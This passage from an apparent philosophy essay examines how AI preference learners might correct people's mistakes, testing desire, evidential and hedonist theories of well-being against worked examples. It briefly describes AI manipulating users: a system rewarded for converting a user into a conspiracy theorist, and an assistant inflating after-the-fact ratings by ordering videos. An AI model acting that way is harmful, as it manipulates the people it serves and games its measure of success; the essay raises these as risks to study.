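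A defender of the argument might reply that stated intentions are irrelevant, because a system that always maximises informed preferences behaves exactly as it would if the informed-desire theory were true and its purpose were to benefit people. That is true, but the system also behaves exactly as it would if its purpose were to respect people's considered choices. We cannot infer a single theory of well-being from the system's behaviour, just as we cannot infer a single reward function from a person's. The doctor who always prolongs life might be following the law, and might believe that some of her patients would be better off dying sooner.

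Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "mistake", which can mean a departure from what a person really wants or from what is good for them. Premise 2 needs only the first meaning, but premise 3 relies on the second. On the informed-desire theory this shift is harmless because the two meanings coincide, but anyone who has not already accepted the theory needs a separate reason to make the shift.

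Some designers do give such a reason. A company connects informed preferences with well-being if it says that its assistant switches off the videos at eleven because this makes users better off, and its only evidence is that informed users would want it to. The economists who estimated that most Danes would be better off under different car taxes similarly connected inferred preferences with welfare. Premise 3 is true of these cases, at least if "treats as what is best" covers any use of preferences to judge how well off people are. The company or the economists could still say that preferences are only their best evidence of what is good for people.

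## The case that learners correct errors about means and keep actual ends

A designer can accept that a learner's corrected ranking describes what is good for a person and still deny that this claim depends on the informed-desire theory. A navigation app that routes a driver around a closed bridge corrects a mistake about the route but keeps the driver's destination. On this view, a preference learner similarly infers a reward function from a person's choices, keeps it, and replaces only the person's planner, which includes false beliefs and bad habits. The learner then serves the ends the person already has, which fits the actual-desire theory.

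This reply challenges premise 4, which seemed true by definition. A corrected ranking orders options, such as two medicines, but the informed-desire theory is about what a person ultimately wants, such as recovery. Someone who learns the facts about the medicines may rank them differently without changing what they ultimately want.

### Ill-informed desires without an informed self

A desire is intrinsic if a person wants the thing for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it only for what it will bring. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, illustrates an instrumental desire with wanting to turn on a CD player in order to hear the Pixies. Desire theorists usually count only intrinsic desires towards well-being, which already excludes many mistaken desires. Ron, the pneumonia patient who asked for the wrong medicine, wanted it only as a means to recovery. An actual-desire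 theorist can disregard that desire and recommend the medicine that works.

But intrinsic desires can be ill-informed too. In one of Heathwood's cases, a thirsty person wants to drink from a river without knowing it is polluted. Suppose the desire to quench the thirst is intrinsic. Critics have argued that the actual-desire theory then implies that drinking is good for the person, and that we should therefore count only the desires of a better-informed self.

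Heathwood replies that satisfying a desire can be good in itself and still bad all things considered. On the simple theory he defends, the well-being in a life is the total intensity of the person's satisfied intrinsic desires minus the total intensity of their frustrated ones. If the thirst has an intensity of 5 and the illness would frustrate desires with a total intensity of 20, drinking comes to 5 − 20 = −15 and staying thirsty to −5. The theory therefore favours staying thirsty, counting only desires that the person has or will have. Heathwood adds that in the few minutes before the illness begins, the drinker is better off than someone with a parched throat.

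Heathwood (2016) points out a further advantage of the actual-desire theory in a later survey, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Someone with an unsuspected allergy to cherries wants a slice of cherry pie. Defenders of the informed-desire theory usually say that this person would stop wanting the pie if they knew about the allergy, but people can know about an allergy and still crave the food. The actual-desire theory counts the later suffering whether or not the craving would go away. An informed-desire theorist can answer that the informed person would, on balance, prefer to stay well, but then the two theories agree about the pie.

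A learner can do the same calculation by accurately forecasting the consequences of each option and scoring them with the reward function it has inferred. Heathwood thinks the simple theory is probably false because of how it treats desires about remote matters, such as the fate of a stranger one once met on a train, and that problem has little to do with mistakes.

### Someone who would come to love opera

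The two theories come apart when information would change what a person wants for its own sake. Let P(o | a) be the true probability that action a leads to outcome o, and let R be the person's present reward function. A learner that corrects only means picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) R(o)

A second learner uses R′, the reward function the person would have after learning more, and picks the action with the highest value of

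Σ P(o | a) R′(o)

For Ron, R and R′ are the same, since learning about the medicines does not change how much he wants to recover. Both learners choose medicine A.

Suppose an assistant plans ten evenings for someone who enjoys films and finds opera dull, but would love opera after a three-evening introductory course. Each film is worth 2, and each evening of the course is worth −1. An opera is worth 0 under R and 5 under R′.

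| Plan | Total under R | Total under R′ | Total by the desires held on each evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten films | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ten operas, no course | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| The course, then seven operas | −3 | 32 | 32 |

The first learner books ten films, while the second books ten operas that would bore the person. The philosopher James Griffin raised this objection to informed-desire theories using the example of caviar, which does not benefit someone who has not acquired the taste for it. The version of the theory that Fumagalli defends can answer this objection because the better-informed self chooses on behalf of the actual person and would presumably book the course first.

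The last column follows Heathwood's theory, on which a desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it when they get the thing. This theory also favours the course. Heathwood compares a man who likes Muzak with a twin who likes Mozart, and suggests that the twin may be better off because his desires are stronger or because he is less likely to get bored. (If neither could ever afford a concert ticket, the simpler taste would probably serve him better.)

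A learner that holds R fixed does not quite follow the actual-desire theory, because a person's actual desires include the ones they will have later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the dangers of holding R fixed and of scoring each moment by the desires held at that moment. A therapy chatbot that keeps using the reward function it first learned from a user who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought may go on encouraging those patterns after the user would have begun to question them. Scoring by the desires of the moment can reward a system for changing people. In the paper's example, Bob gives −100 to the first conspiracy theory an AI system shows him, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives +100 to each one after that. Over three or more steps, converting him produces the highest total.

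The opera example also assumes that the person wants films for their own sake. Perhaps they want enjoyable evenings, and films are only a means. In that case the present reward function scores enjoyment, and the first learner books the course as well. A record of cinema tickets is consistent with either desire, so the designers must decide what the reward function takes as input before they can say which corrections leave it unchanged.

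### A donut shop on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that tries to separate what a person wants from two kinds of error, false belief and hyperbolic discounting. The discounting is as in Skalse and Abate's gym example, except that the learner also infers how impatient the person is. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, so a higher k means more impatience.

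Their simulated people walk around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice is "naive", meaning she does not foresee her own changes of mind. She sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a branch of a donut chain, and eats there instead. Invented numbers, with k = 1, show how this can happen. Suppose a donut brings 6 at once and −5 a step later, while lunch at the cafe brings 1 and then 3. From the starting point, the nearest donut shop is three steps away and the cafe is five. A donut is then worth 6/4 − 5/5 = 0.5 and the cafe 1/6 + 3/7, or about 0.6, so Alice heads for the cafe. On the way, she reaches the door of another donut shop, one step from the cafe. The donut is now worth 6 − 5/2 = 3.5 and the cafe 1/2 + 3/3 = 1.5, so she goes in.

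Beth has similar wants but is "sophisticated": she predicts that she would give in, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The learner starts with a range of possible rewards, beliefs, noise levels and degrees of impatience, and treats every value in the range as equally likely. It also allows for people who are naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain the observed route. Alice's route is hard to explain as a rational plan, because she could have gone to a closer branch of the donut chain if she wanted a donut, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the cafe. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and believed the shop was open.

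Evans and colleagues compared the learner with human judges in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the walker knew all the facts, and showed them earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. Asked to rate four explanations, people gave the highest scores to giving in to temptation for Alice's route and to avoiding it for Beth's.
- Without that background, 31 people wrote their own explanations of Alice's route and 40 of Beth's. Both the people and the learner now favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation.
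- Another 50 people saw three walks by one person, two ending at the donut chain and one at the cafe. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the judges agreed. A learner that ignored impatience concluded that the walker preferred donuts.

The margin of error on the 54% was seven percentage points, so the judges were close to evenly split. The comparison also measures only how closely the learner's attributions resemble people's. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

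The reply works well for false beliefs. If Beth wants noodles and thinks a closed noodle shop is open, an assistant can tell her it is closed or find her another that is open. Her desire for noodles doesn't change, and nobody needs to ask what she would want if she knew more about noodles. The learner does have to work out whether she wanted noodles, but that is a question about what she actually wants.

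### Impatience as an error and as a want

Impatience is harder to classify. Evans and colleagues treat it as part of the planner and try to infer people's undiscounted preferences. In the numerical example, the undiscounted totals are 4 for the cafe and 1 for the donut. But at the door of the shop, Alice wants the donut more. An assistant that steers her past the shop puts the preference she had at the start of her walk ahead of her current one.

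In their slides on this work, Evans and colleagues describe the reward function as the "enduring cause" of behaviour, as opposed to its contingent effects. Looking for an enduring cause is a sensible way to find what will predict choices in new situations. But endurance is not a reason to assign impatience to the planner rather than to the reward function, because a person can be impatient all their life and lose interest in vegetarian food within a month.

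The same temptation can also come from two sets of wants. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) describes a person with an impulsive system that values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, and a reflective system that values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. The reflective system chooses, but incurs a penalty for overriding the impulsive one. If that penalty is 3 for each unit of reward the impulsive system loses, kale now is worth 1 − 3 = −2, less than the donut's −1. For tomorrow's snack, the impulsive system discounts rewards to 0.6 of their value and the reflective system to 0.99, so kale is worth 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81 and the donut −0.99. The person therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

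Peysakhovich notes that under the two-system model it is clear whether an intervention helps the person, provided that the reflective system's rewards are the person's true ones. Under hyperbolic discounting, the answer depends on which moment's self matters. An assistant that offers kale could be correcting an error in how the person weighs time if the person discounts hyperbolically. Under the two-system model, it could be overriding one of the person's two sets of wants, and so no longer correcting only means.

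Skalse and Abate prove that a learner cannot in general identify the best plan from a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour, even if it knows exactly how the person discounts. The learner built by Evans and colleagues still reaches a conclusion because it starts with assumptions about which rewards are likely and treats a restaurant as equally rewarding on every walk.

The assistant also has to decide how to plan. Skalse and Abate distinguish three policies, using the example of a person who wants to join a gym but would rather go home once they get there. A resolute policy follows the initial plan, so the person joins and exercises. A naive policy makes a new plan at each step, so they join and go home. A sophisticated policy anticipates the change of mind, so they never join. With exponential discounting, the three policies coincide.

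Heathwood's theory helps the reply by showing that correcting for impatience does not require an informed-desire theory. He considers someone who knows they need a dentist but wants to avoid the drilling. Staying away would satisfy that desire but frustrate many later ones, such as the desire to eat without pain. The theory adds up desires at their full strength whenever they occur, so it favours going to the dentist. It would likewise count in full the desires that watching late-night videos frustrates the next day.

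But the equal weight given to every moment comes from Heathwood's theory, not from Alice's choices. Other desire theorists look to people's desires about their lives as a whole. Someone could also hold that whatever Alice most wants when she chooses is best for her. These theories all count actual desires, but they can differ on whether the donut is good for her.

Beth takes a detour to avoid temptation, which shows that at the start of the walk she did not want to act on her later craving. This looks like better evidence, but it does not establish that her earlier wish should override the craving, because at the door of the shop she might regret her plan.

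Choices also don't always reveal the kind of want that matters for well-being. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, argues that desires do not always motivate people in proportion to their strength. If so, the reward gap that best predicts a choice may not match how much the person wants each option. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about it. A preference learner would probably infer that radios being on has a high reward for him, but on Heathwood's view, turning them on does him no good.

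Heathwood applies the same distinction to a smoker who spends a month resisting intense cravings and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. At every moment the man did what he was most disposed to do, but the month was miserable and brought no later benefit. Heathwood proposes to count the craving toward the man's well-being and leave out the resolution to quit. Many designers would do the opposite and treat the craving as the error, and both they and Heathwood could say that they were serving the man's actual ends.

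### Anchoring and framing

Anchoring raises the same difficulty without any delay between choice and reward. *Anchoring vs taste* (2019) describes a buyer who watches a film and then names a price for a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100, and the buyer offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another, the film reveals whether the bar contains nuts, and the buyer offers £1 if it doesn't and £3 if it does. In each case one detail of the film raises the offer by £2, but most people would call the first effect a bias and the second a taste.

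The essay locates the difference in the buyer's mind. One part of the mind lists the facts that seem relevant, and another uses the list to estimate a price. The list includes the nuts but not the number on the wheel, although that number also affects the estimate. If only listed facts can bear on the reward, anchoring is an error and liking nuts is a preference. The essay calls this condition a normative assumption. A buyer with the opposite list would behave in the same way, but anchoring would then count as a preference and liking nuts as an error.

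*Three anchorings* adds a case in between, in which people pay less for chocolate because the seller is rude. This is a mistake if they care only about the chocolate, but a preference if they also care about how people treat them. The essay calls it encouraging that people nearly always agree about the number and the taste, and predicts more disagreement about the rudeness.

Whether a framing effect counts as an error also depends on the inputs to the reward function. A patient's answer about an operation may depend on whether the doctor mentions the 90% who survive or the 10% who die. If the reward function scores only survival and death, both descriptions have the same expected reward, so the difference between the answers must be an error. If it also scores the fear a patient feels when signing the form, the description can change what the patient wants. A designer who leaves fear out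 has decided that it does not matter here, or at least that it should not affect the decision.

Carroll and colleagues class the correction of cognitive biases as optimising a "privileged" reward function, meaning one that somebody has picked as correct, and they list the need for this normative choice among the approach's weaknesses. In their framework, anything that affects how a person evaluates outcomes, including beliefs, changes that person's reward function. This seems too broad for the closed noodle shop, where the assistant can keep Beth's wish for noodles and correct only her forecast. It better describes corrections for impatience and anchoring, because somebody has to decide which evaluations belong to the reward function before a learner can hold it fixed. A learner that makes those corrections may still follow an actual-desire theory, but its designers cannot show this merely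 by pointing out that they left the reward function unchanged.

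## The case that choices are only evidence of what is good for a person

Designers can avoid the dispute over means and ends if they drop the constitutive claim that a person's good consists in getting what they (suitably) want. They can instead make the evidential claim that a person's choices are a useful but fallible sign of what is good for them, whatever that consists in. The reason is that people usually know something about what is good for them and tend to choose it. Desire theorists make the constitutive claim, but hedonists, objective-list theorists and people with no settled view about well-being can all accept the evidential one.

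The evidential claim challenges premise 4 of the argument that learners apply an informed-desire theory. According to that premise, treating a corrected ranking as what is best for a person amounts to applying the theory. But someone might treat the ranking only as an estimate of what is best. Similarly, a doctor treats a high thermometer reading only as evidence of a fever. She can discard a reading taken just after a hot drink without changing her mind about what a fever is.

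Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, use the evidential claim to defend cost-benefit analysis, which measures the benefits of a policy by what people would pay for them. Economists have valued COVID-19 vaccines this way (Kwarciński and Turek 2021, *Can Normative Economics Be Convincing Without the Notion of Well-Being?*). Someone who wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous might pay nothing for it, although it would do them good. Someone else might pay a great deal, mainly to protect a frail parent. Hausman and McPherson conclude from these two kinds of case, false belief and concern for others, that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. They then argue that economists never needed to assume it was, because people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably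 well what will serve them.

The informed-desire theory already disregards preferences that rest on factual errors, so the cases of false belief do not count against it. Concern for others is a more serious problem for the theory, because a fully informed person may still want to protect a parent even when doing so reduces their own well-being.

### Hausman's conditions in a learner's model

Hausman developed the view in a 2012 book, where he wrote that preferences can be evidence of well-being "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts". Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions under which Hausman allows choices to count as evidence:

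- People have true beliefs about the options open to them.
- They are competent judges of what is good for them.
- Their choices aim at their own good.

Hersch illustrates all three with a drink that contains arsenic. Someone might drink it because they don't know what arsenic is, or because emotional distress leads them to misjudge whether dying would be good for them. They might also drink it knowingly, because it is the only way to convince the authorities that millions of people's water supply is poisoned. The choice doesn't show that the drink is good for the drinker in any of these cases.

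These conditions can be written into a preference learner. Let w(o) be how good outcome o is for the person, on whichever theory of well-being is true. The learner never observes w. It observes choices, which depend on how attractive each option a seems to the person:

U(a) = Σ q(o | a) × (j(o) + m(o))

Here q(o | a) is the probability the person assigns to outcome o if they take option a, and j(o) is how good they judge that outcome to be for them. m(o) covers anything else that moves them towards or away from the outcome, such as concern for a friend or a craving. Under the Boltzmann rule, the person chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(β U(a)).

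| Condition | In the model | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | q gives the true probabilities | Ron asks for the medicine that is less likely to cure him |
| Competent judgement | j equals w | A person in distress misjudges whether dying would be good for them |
| Aiming at one's own good | m is zero | A smoker knows that quitting would be better but gives in to the craving |

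If all three conditions hold, U(a) is the person's expected well-being, and w replaces the reward in a standard learner. A rationality assumption is then a claim about how reliably choices indicate well-being. If β is zero, for example, choices are no evidence of it. Kwarciński and Turek add that Hausman also requires stable and consistent preferences, without which no single U would describe the person.

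On the evidential reading, how much a learner can conclude from repeated choices also depends on whether the person's errors are independent. The late-night viewer watched videos on 22 nights and went to bed on time on eight. Suppose the viewer has a 60% chance each night of choosing the option that is better for them, and that errors on different nights are independent. The record then favours the hypothesis that watching is better by a factor of (0.6 / 0.4)^14, or about 290. But the errors may have a common cause. Suppose instead that a lasting disposition determines what the viewer does on most nights, and that 60% of people have a disposition towards the option that is better for them. The thirty nights then show only which disposition the viewer has, and the factor is 1.5. Observing more nights would give a more precise estimate of what the viewer tends to do, but would add almost no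 evidence about whether it is good for them.

### Choices made for other people

The condition that choices aim at the person's own good would matter even for someone who never made an error. In another of Hersch's examples, a mildly hungry person gives their sandwich to a starving stranger, knowing they will stay hungry. Suppose eating the sandwich would add 1 to the giver's well-being and giving it away would add 0, but concern for the stranger adds 2 to the appeal of giving. With β = 1, the person gives the sandwich away 73% of the time. A learner that treats the whole appeal of each option as well-being estimates that giving the sandwich away is better for the giver by 1, when it is actually worse by 1.

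Someone who cared nothing for the stranger but enjoyed being generous would make the same choices if giving were worth 2 to them and eating 1, so the learner cannot tell the two people apart by their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerned uncertainty about the planner, but this uncertainty remains when the learner knows the planner and has inferred exactly how much the person wants each option. The learner still has to work out how much of what the person wants is for their own benefit.

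A reward function inferred from all of a person's choices is not yet a measure of that person's well-being. If a man spends every weekend looking after his father, a learner would infer that those weekends have a high reward for him, since he keeps choosing them. A health service that used inferred rewards to decide which carers most needed a break might then rank him last because he is so devoted.

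Whether a designer should remove such sacrifices depends on what the system is for. Thoma (2020) mentions respect for a person's autonomy as a reason to defer to them, along with humility about how well anyone else can know what is good for them. Designers who want an assistant to defer to its user for either reason would keep m in the reward function, and the assistant would hand over the sandwich. They need to remove m only if they use the learner to estimate how well off the user is.

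Paid raters who compare chatbot answers mostly fail this condition too, since they apply a developer's criterion to answers meant for users they don't know. Their choices may be evidence of what is good for those users, but only if the criterion concerns the users' interests and the raters judge those interests well.

It is also hard to say which of a person's motives concern his own good. The carer may regard his father's comfort as part of what is good for him. A hedonist would agree only to the extent that the carer takes pleasure in that comfort or would suffer without it. An objective-list theorist who includes close relationships might count the weekends as good for the carer even if they exhaust him. The theories therefore disagree over whether a given motive belongs in j or in m. In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* (2020), Hersch argues that anyone who hopes to do without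 a theory of well-being must still separate self-interested preferences from the rest, but has no standard for doing so.

### Judgements in place of preferences

"Self-interested" is difficult to define, even setting aside disagreements between theories. It cannot mean only that a preference is about oneself, because someone who wants to suffer for his crime has a preference about himself that does not aim at his own good. It also cannot mean that the preference actually serves the person's good, because the evidential claim would then be true by definition, and nobody could use it to find out what is good for anyone.

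Preferences seem redundant as evidence if we instead call a preference self-interested when it matches the person's own judgement about which option is better for them. In every case the evidential claim covers, the person would then prefer an option exactly when they judge it better for them, so the judgement would be just as good a sign as the preference. The claim also relies on people being good judges of their own interests, so the judgement is what connects the preference to the person's good.

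For a learner, a choice is therefore evidence of what the person judges to be better for them, and that judgement is in turn evidence of what is better for them. Suppose a person's judgement about which of two options is better for them is right 80% of the time, and their choice matches their judgement 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the person chooses the better option in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. A designer who can find out the person's judgement would do better to use it directly. The viewer's statement that they want to be asleep by eleven could then outweigh 22 nights of videos, provided it expresses a judgement about their own good and not just what they think a sensible adult should say.

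Choices can still be useful, since a learner often cannot observe the judgement and must infer it from behaviour. People also like things they have never formed a judgement about. Someone may discover that she loves a band only by noticing how often she has played its songs. Her replays are evidence of what is good for her because she enjoys the music, which is a different explanation from the one Hausman and McPherson offer.

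Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson have not yet shown that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of well-being, or that they are in some other sense the best evidence available. The best available evidence may still not be reliable enough to act on. For example, a sign that is right 55% of the time is the best available if every other sign is right 52% of the time, but few people would want an assistant to switch off their screen based on it.

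### Platitudes as a test of reliability

Checking whether someone judges their own good correctly seems to require knowing what their good is. Hausman proposes relying on platitudes, for example that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. He holds that these do not depend on any philosophical theory of what is good in itself.

Hersch argues on Hausman's behalf that choices are worth studying even if we already know from platitudes what is good for people. Policy-makers can use cases that a platitude covers to test whether the conditions hold, and then rely on choices in similar cases that no platitude covers, such as whether school uniforms should be made of cotton or polyester.

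A learner could apply the same test to a labelled sample. Suppose a person has made 200 choices in which a platitude identifies the better option, such as whether to eat food that makes them ill, and chose the better option 180 times. The designers might then treat the person's other choices as 90% reliable. But someone who sensibly avoids food poisoning may still be bad at judging when to stop watching videos, where the temptation is stronger and the harm is smaller and comes later. Hersch sets this problem aside as an instance of the general problem of induction. For a learner it is a practical problem, because the choices it most needs to check are often unlike those that platitudes cover.

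Platitudes also hold only when other things are equal. Most people would agree that a weekend of recreation is better for someone than a weekend of work, but other things are not equal in Hersch's example of Casey, who could earn an extra million dollars by working one weekend instead of going rock climbing. Everyday choices usually trade one good thing against another, so platitudes would settle only a small share of them.

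### When choices and other measures disagree

Hersch's main objection is that platitudes support other measures of well-being just as much as they support choices. Life-satisfaction surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and it is a platitude that people can often tell how well their lives are going. People can also use platitudes to recognise when survey answers are misleading. In one experiment, people reported being much happier with their lives after finding a dime on a copy machine, though hardly anyone thinks that a dime makes a life much better. Amartya Sen described destitute labourers who might say that their lives were going well, though most people would doubt that they were. Platitudes can likewise be used to judge when objective indicators, such as life expectancy and literacy, are good signs of well-being.

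So choices and surveys can each pass their own test and still support different policies. Hersch accepts that the measures mostly agree, but argues that they can diverge on matters as important as whether economic growth makes people better off. Choices may be easier to measure, or relying on them may respect autonomy more, but neither advantage makes them a better measure of well-being. Hersch concludes that policy-makers facing such a conflict have to adopt a theory of well-being, decide on purely practical grounds, or stop trying to promote well-being.

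A learner can combine several imperfect signs of what is good for a person, weighting each by its reliability, but this answers Hersch's objection only where theories of well-being agree on how reliable each sign is. Suppose choices identify the better of two options 90% of the time and surveys 70% of the time, with independent errors. If they disagree, the odds that the choice is right are 27 to 7, or about 79%. This calculation uses no theory of well-being, but it requires the two reliability figures, and platitudes supply those only for cases that nobody disputes. In disputed cases, a hedonist might rate reports of mood at 95% and choices at 60%, while a desire theorist might do the reverse. When the two signs conflict, the calculation would then favor the mood report on the hedonist's figures and the choice on the desire theorist's.

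### Hausman's later answer

Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, defends a more modest position that makes "cautious use of preferences as indicators of well-being". The paper responds to the economist Robert Sugden, who wants economists to assess policies by the opportunities they offer people and not by their effects on welfare. In one of Sugden's examples, a father gives his child the Christmas present the child most wants, although he believes another would bring more satisfaction. Hausman replies that parents buy the present because they expect it to bring pleasure. If they thought the toy would frighten the child, they would have good reason not to buy it, however much the child wanted it.

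Kwarciński and Turek report four factors that, according to Hausman, make preferences weak indicators of well-being:

- false beliefs, such as thinking it is warm outside and dressing for it when it is cold
- poor evaluative judgement, as when children lack the experience to choose well or adults are confused by probabilities
- temporary incompetence caused by drugs, distress or lack of sleep
- preferences that are not self-interested, whether out of kindness or malice

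When none of these is present, Hausman considers preferences a useful guide.

Kwarciński and Turek accept that the factors are plausible but doubt that economists can tell when they apply. Experts disagree about the long-term effects of Brexit, so it is unclear whose beliefs about it are false. Lack of sleep is not always visible, and behaviour alone does not show whether someone acted out of self-interest or altruism. They also give three reasons to prefer a theory of well-being to Hausman's reliance on common sense. Psychologists have shown that intuition is unreliable, people can argue for and against a theory, and only a theory can defeat the standard economic view that welfare is preference satisfaction.

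These reasons are not equally strong. People can argue about common-sense judgements too, and a single clear case of an informed person who sacrifices their own good is a problem for the standard view whether or not anyone has a replacement. Some of the difficulties in detecting the four factors are also unrelated to theories of well-being. A sleep tracker can show that a user was awake for most of the night, and a test of attention can show that the lack of sleep affected them. Poor evaluative judgement is harder to detect, because calling someone's judgement poor requires a standard for good judgement. Common sense provides a standard in obvious cases, such as a small child who wants only sweets for dinner, but it gives much less guidance about an adult who gives up a secure career to write poetry.

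Hausman's caution suits an assistant better than it suits a government. As Hersch notes in the later paper, whoever sets a national budget has to compare health with education, and so needs a view of well-being as a whole. An assistant can leave a doubtful choice to its user. But it may still have to choose a default, such as whether the next video plays automatically, and keeping the existing default also affects what people do.

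### Discounting a choice and correcting it

Hausman's four factors indicate when a preference is weak evidence, but not what the person should have preferred instead. Heutel (2024) argues in *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics* that the evidential view does not justify purifying preferences, which means removing their anomalies before using them to assess welfare. Heutel also argues that the view has implausible implications without purification. If patients accept an operation when the doctor mentions survival and refuse it when the doctor mentions death, their unpurified choices are evidence both that the operation is good for them and that it isn't.

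This is a problem for preference learners, since most of those that allow for mistakes do more than ignore doubtful choices. Treating choices as evidence suggests a partial answer. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, one can subtract two degrees and keep using it. Recalculating Ron's choice of medicine with the true chances removes a known error in the same way. The correction makes better use of the evidence without implying that Ron's good consists in getting what he would want if he were informed.

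The answer works less well for framing and impatience, because the learner doesn't know the size of the error or even its direction. On the evidential view, it is a factual question whether the viewer's afternoon judgement or the one at eleven o'clock more often matches what is good for the viewer. To answer it, a designer needs some other measure of well-being to check both judgements against.

Designers who have such a measure can use a learner without committing to the informed-desire theory. The same program could estimate the hidden quantity w from choices whether w is pleasure, friendship and knowledge, or satisfied desires. But the measure must be something other than informed choice. Suppose a company tests its assistant by asking users the next afternoon whether they are glad it switched off the videos, and counts every yes as a success. If the company treats those answers as settling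 what was good for the users, it has adopted a desire theory. It treats them as evidence only if it would accept that they could be wrong, for instance if users who were glad of the early nights turned out to be no happier, healthier or closer to their friends after a year.

Platitudes can support that kind of check when all the signs point the same way. When they conflict, designers need at least part of a theory of well-being. Hersch's later paper proposes a compromise between theories for use in public policy, on which well-being consists of "endorsed veridical experiences", roughly experiences that a person endorses and that are not illusions. *Theories of well-being and well-being policy* argues that informative assessments of welfare often depend on a specific theory, and that policy-makers should openly say which one they use. Likewise, a company that calls its assistant's corrections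 80% reliable should say whether it compared them with users' moods or with their health a year later, because the figure could be quite different for each.

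## How hedonists and objective-list theorists would identify mistakes

A company applies a hedonist's standard if it checks its assistant's corrections against users' moods, and an objective-list theorist's if it checks them against users' health and friendships. Designers could also build either standard into the learner itself. On both theories, a choice can be a mistake even if the person knows all the facts and stands by it, whereas an informed-desire theorist would have no grounds for calling it one.

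### Adding up pleasure

For a hedonist, a choice is a mistake if it brings less pleasure over time than an alternative would have. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, show how one might measure this. They distinguish decision utility from experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and economists infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels. The reward function of an ordinary preference learner is an estimate of decision utility.

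In one example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which shocks him when he uses it. He never remembers the shock, so every morning he is indifferent between the toasters. A preference learner would assign both the same reward, although one of them hurts him.

The basic unit of experienced utility is instant utility, the pleasantness of a single moment. People can report it as it happens, for example by moving a sliding knob or answering a beeper. To combine the moments into a total, Kahneman and colleagues adopt three axioms:

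- Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, does not change the total.
- Making a moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that, given some technical conditions, the axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the rating at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value 0. If differences between ratings are meaningful, so that going from 1 to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 5 to 6, v is unnecessary and the total is the area under the curve of ratings.

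Suppose the late-night viewer's ratings average 2 during two hours of videos and −0.5 during twelve tired hours the next day, while an early night and a rested day both rate 0. Watching totals 2 × 2 − 12 × 0.5 = −2 and sleeping totals 0, so sleep is better. A hedonist's learner would predict these ratings for each option and recommend the option with the highest total. It would not have to classify the half weight the viewer gives tomorrow as an error or as part of what the viewer wants, because the total counts every moment equally, whenever it occurs.

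But the hedonist needs other assumptions that the ratings don't provide. If the ratings only rank moments from worse to better, v could map 2 to 4 and leave −0.5 unchanged. Watching would then total 8 − 6 = 2 and rank above sleep.

The third axiom can also be disputed, because it implies that the order of good and bad periods does not matter. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the ratings already include any effect of one period on the next. For instance, a strenuous walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis, and the afternoon's ratings would reflect that. Someone could still hold that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same feelings. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also finds philosophical problems with evaluating periods separately and with ignoring when they occur.

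### Choosing more pain

Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. With β = 1, a preference learner would assign the longer trial a reward about 0.8 higher than that of the shorter one.

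People seem to judge an episode by averaging its worst moment and its end, and give almost no weight to how long it lasted. In a study of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and these patients rated the whole procedure as less bad than the other patients did.

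This is a problem for any learner that relies on ratings people give afterwards. An assistant that asks every night how the evening went measures remembered utility. It could improve its ratings by saving the funniest video for last, even if the viewer had been bored for an hour and would be tired the next day.

Hedonists and most informed-desire theorists would say that the people who chose the longer trial made a mistake. When people compare written descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side, they almost always choose the one with less pain. The man with amnesia would also avoid the faulty toaster if he remembered the shock. The theories disagree only when someone knows which option would be more pleasant and still chooses the other. Kahneman and colleagues apply their analysis only where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility the relevant criterion, so they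 do not claim that such a choice is always a mistake.

### Scoring choices against a list

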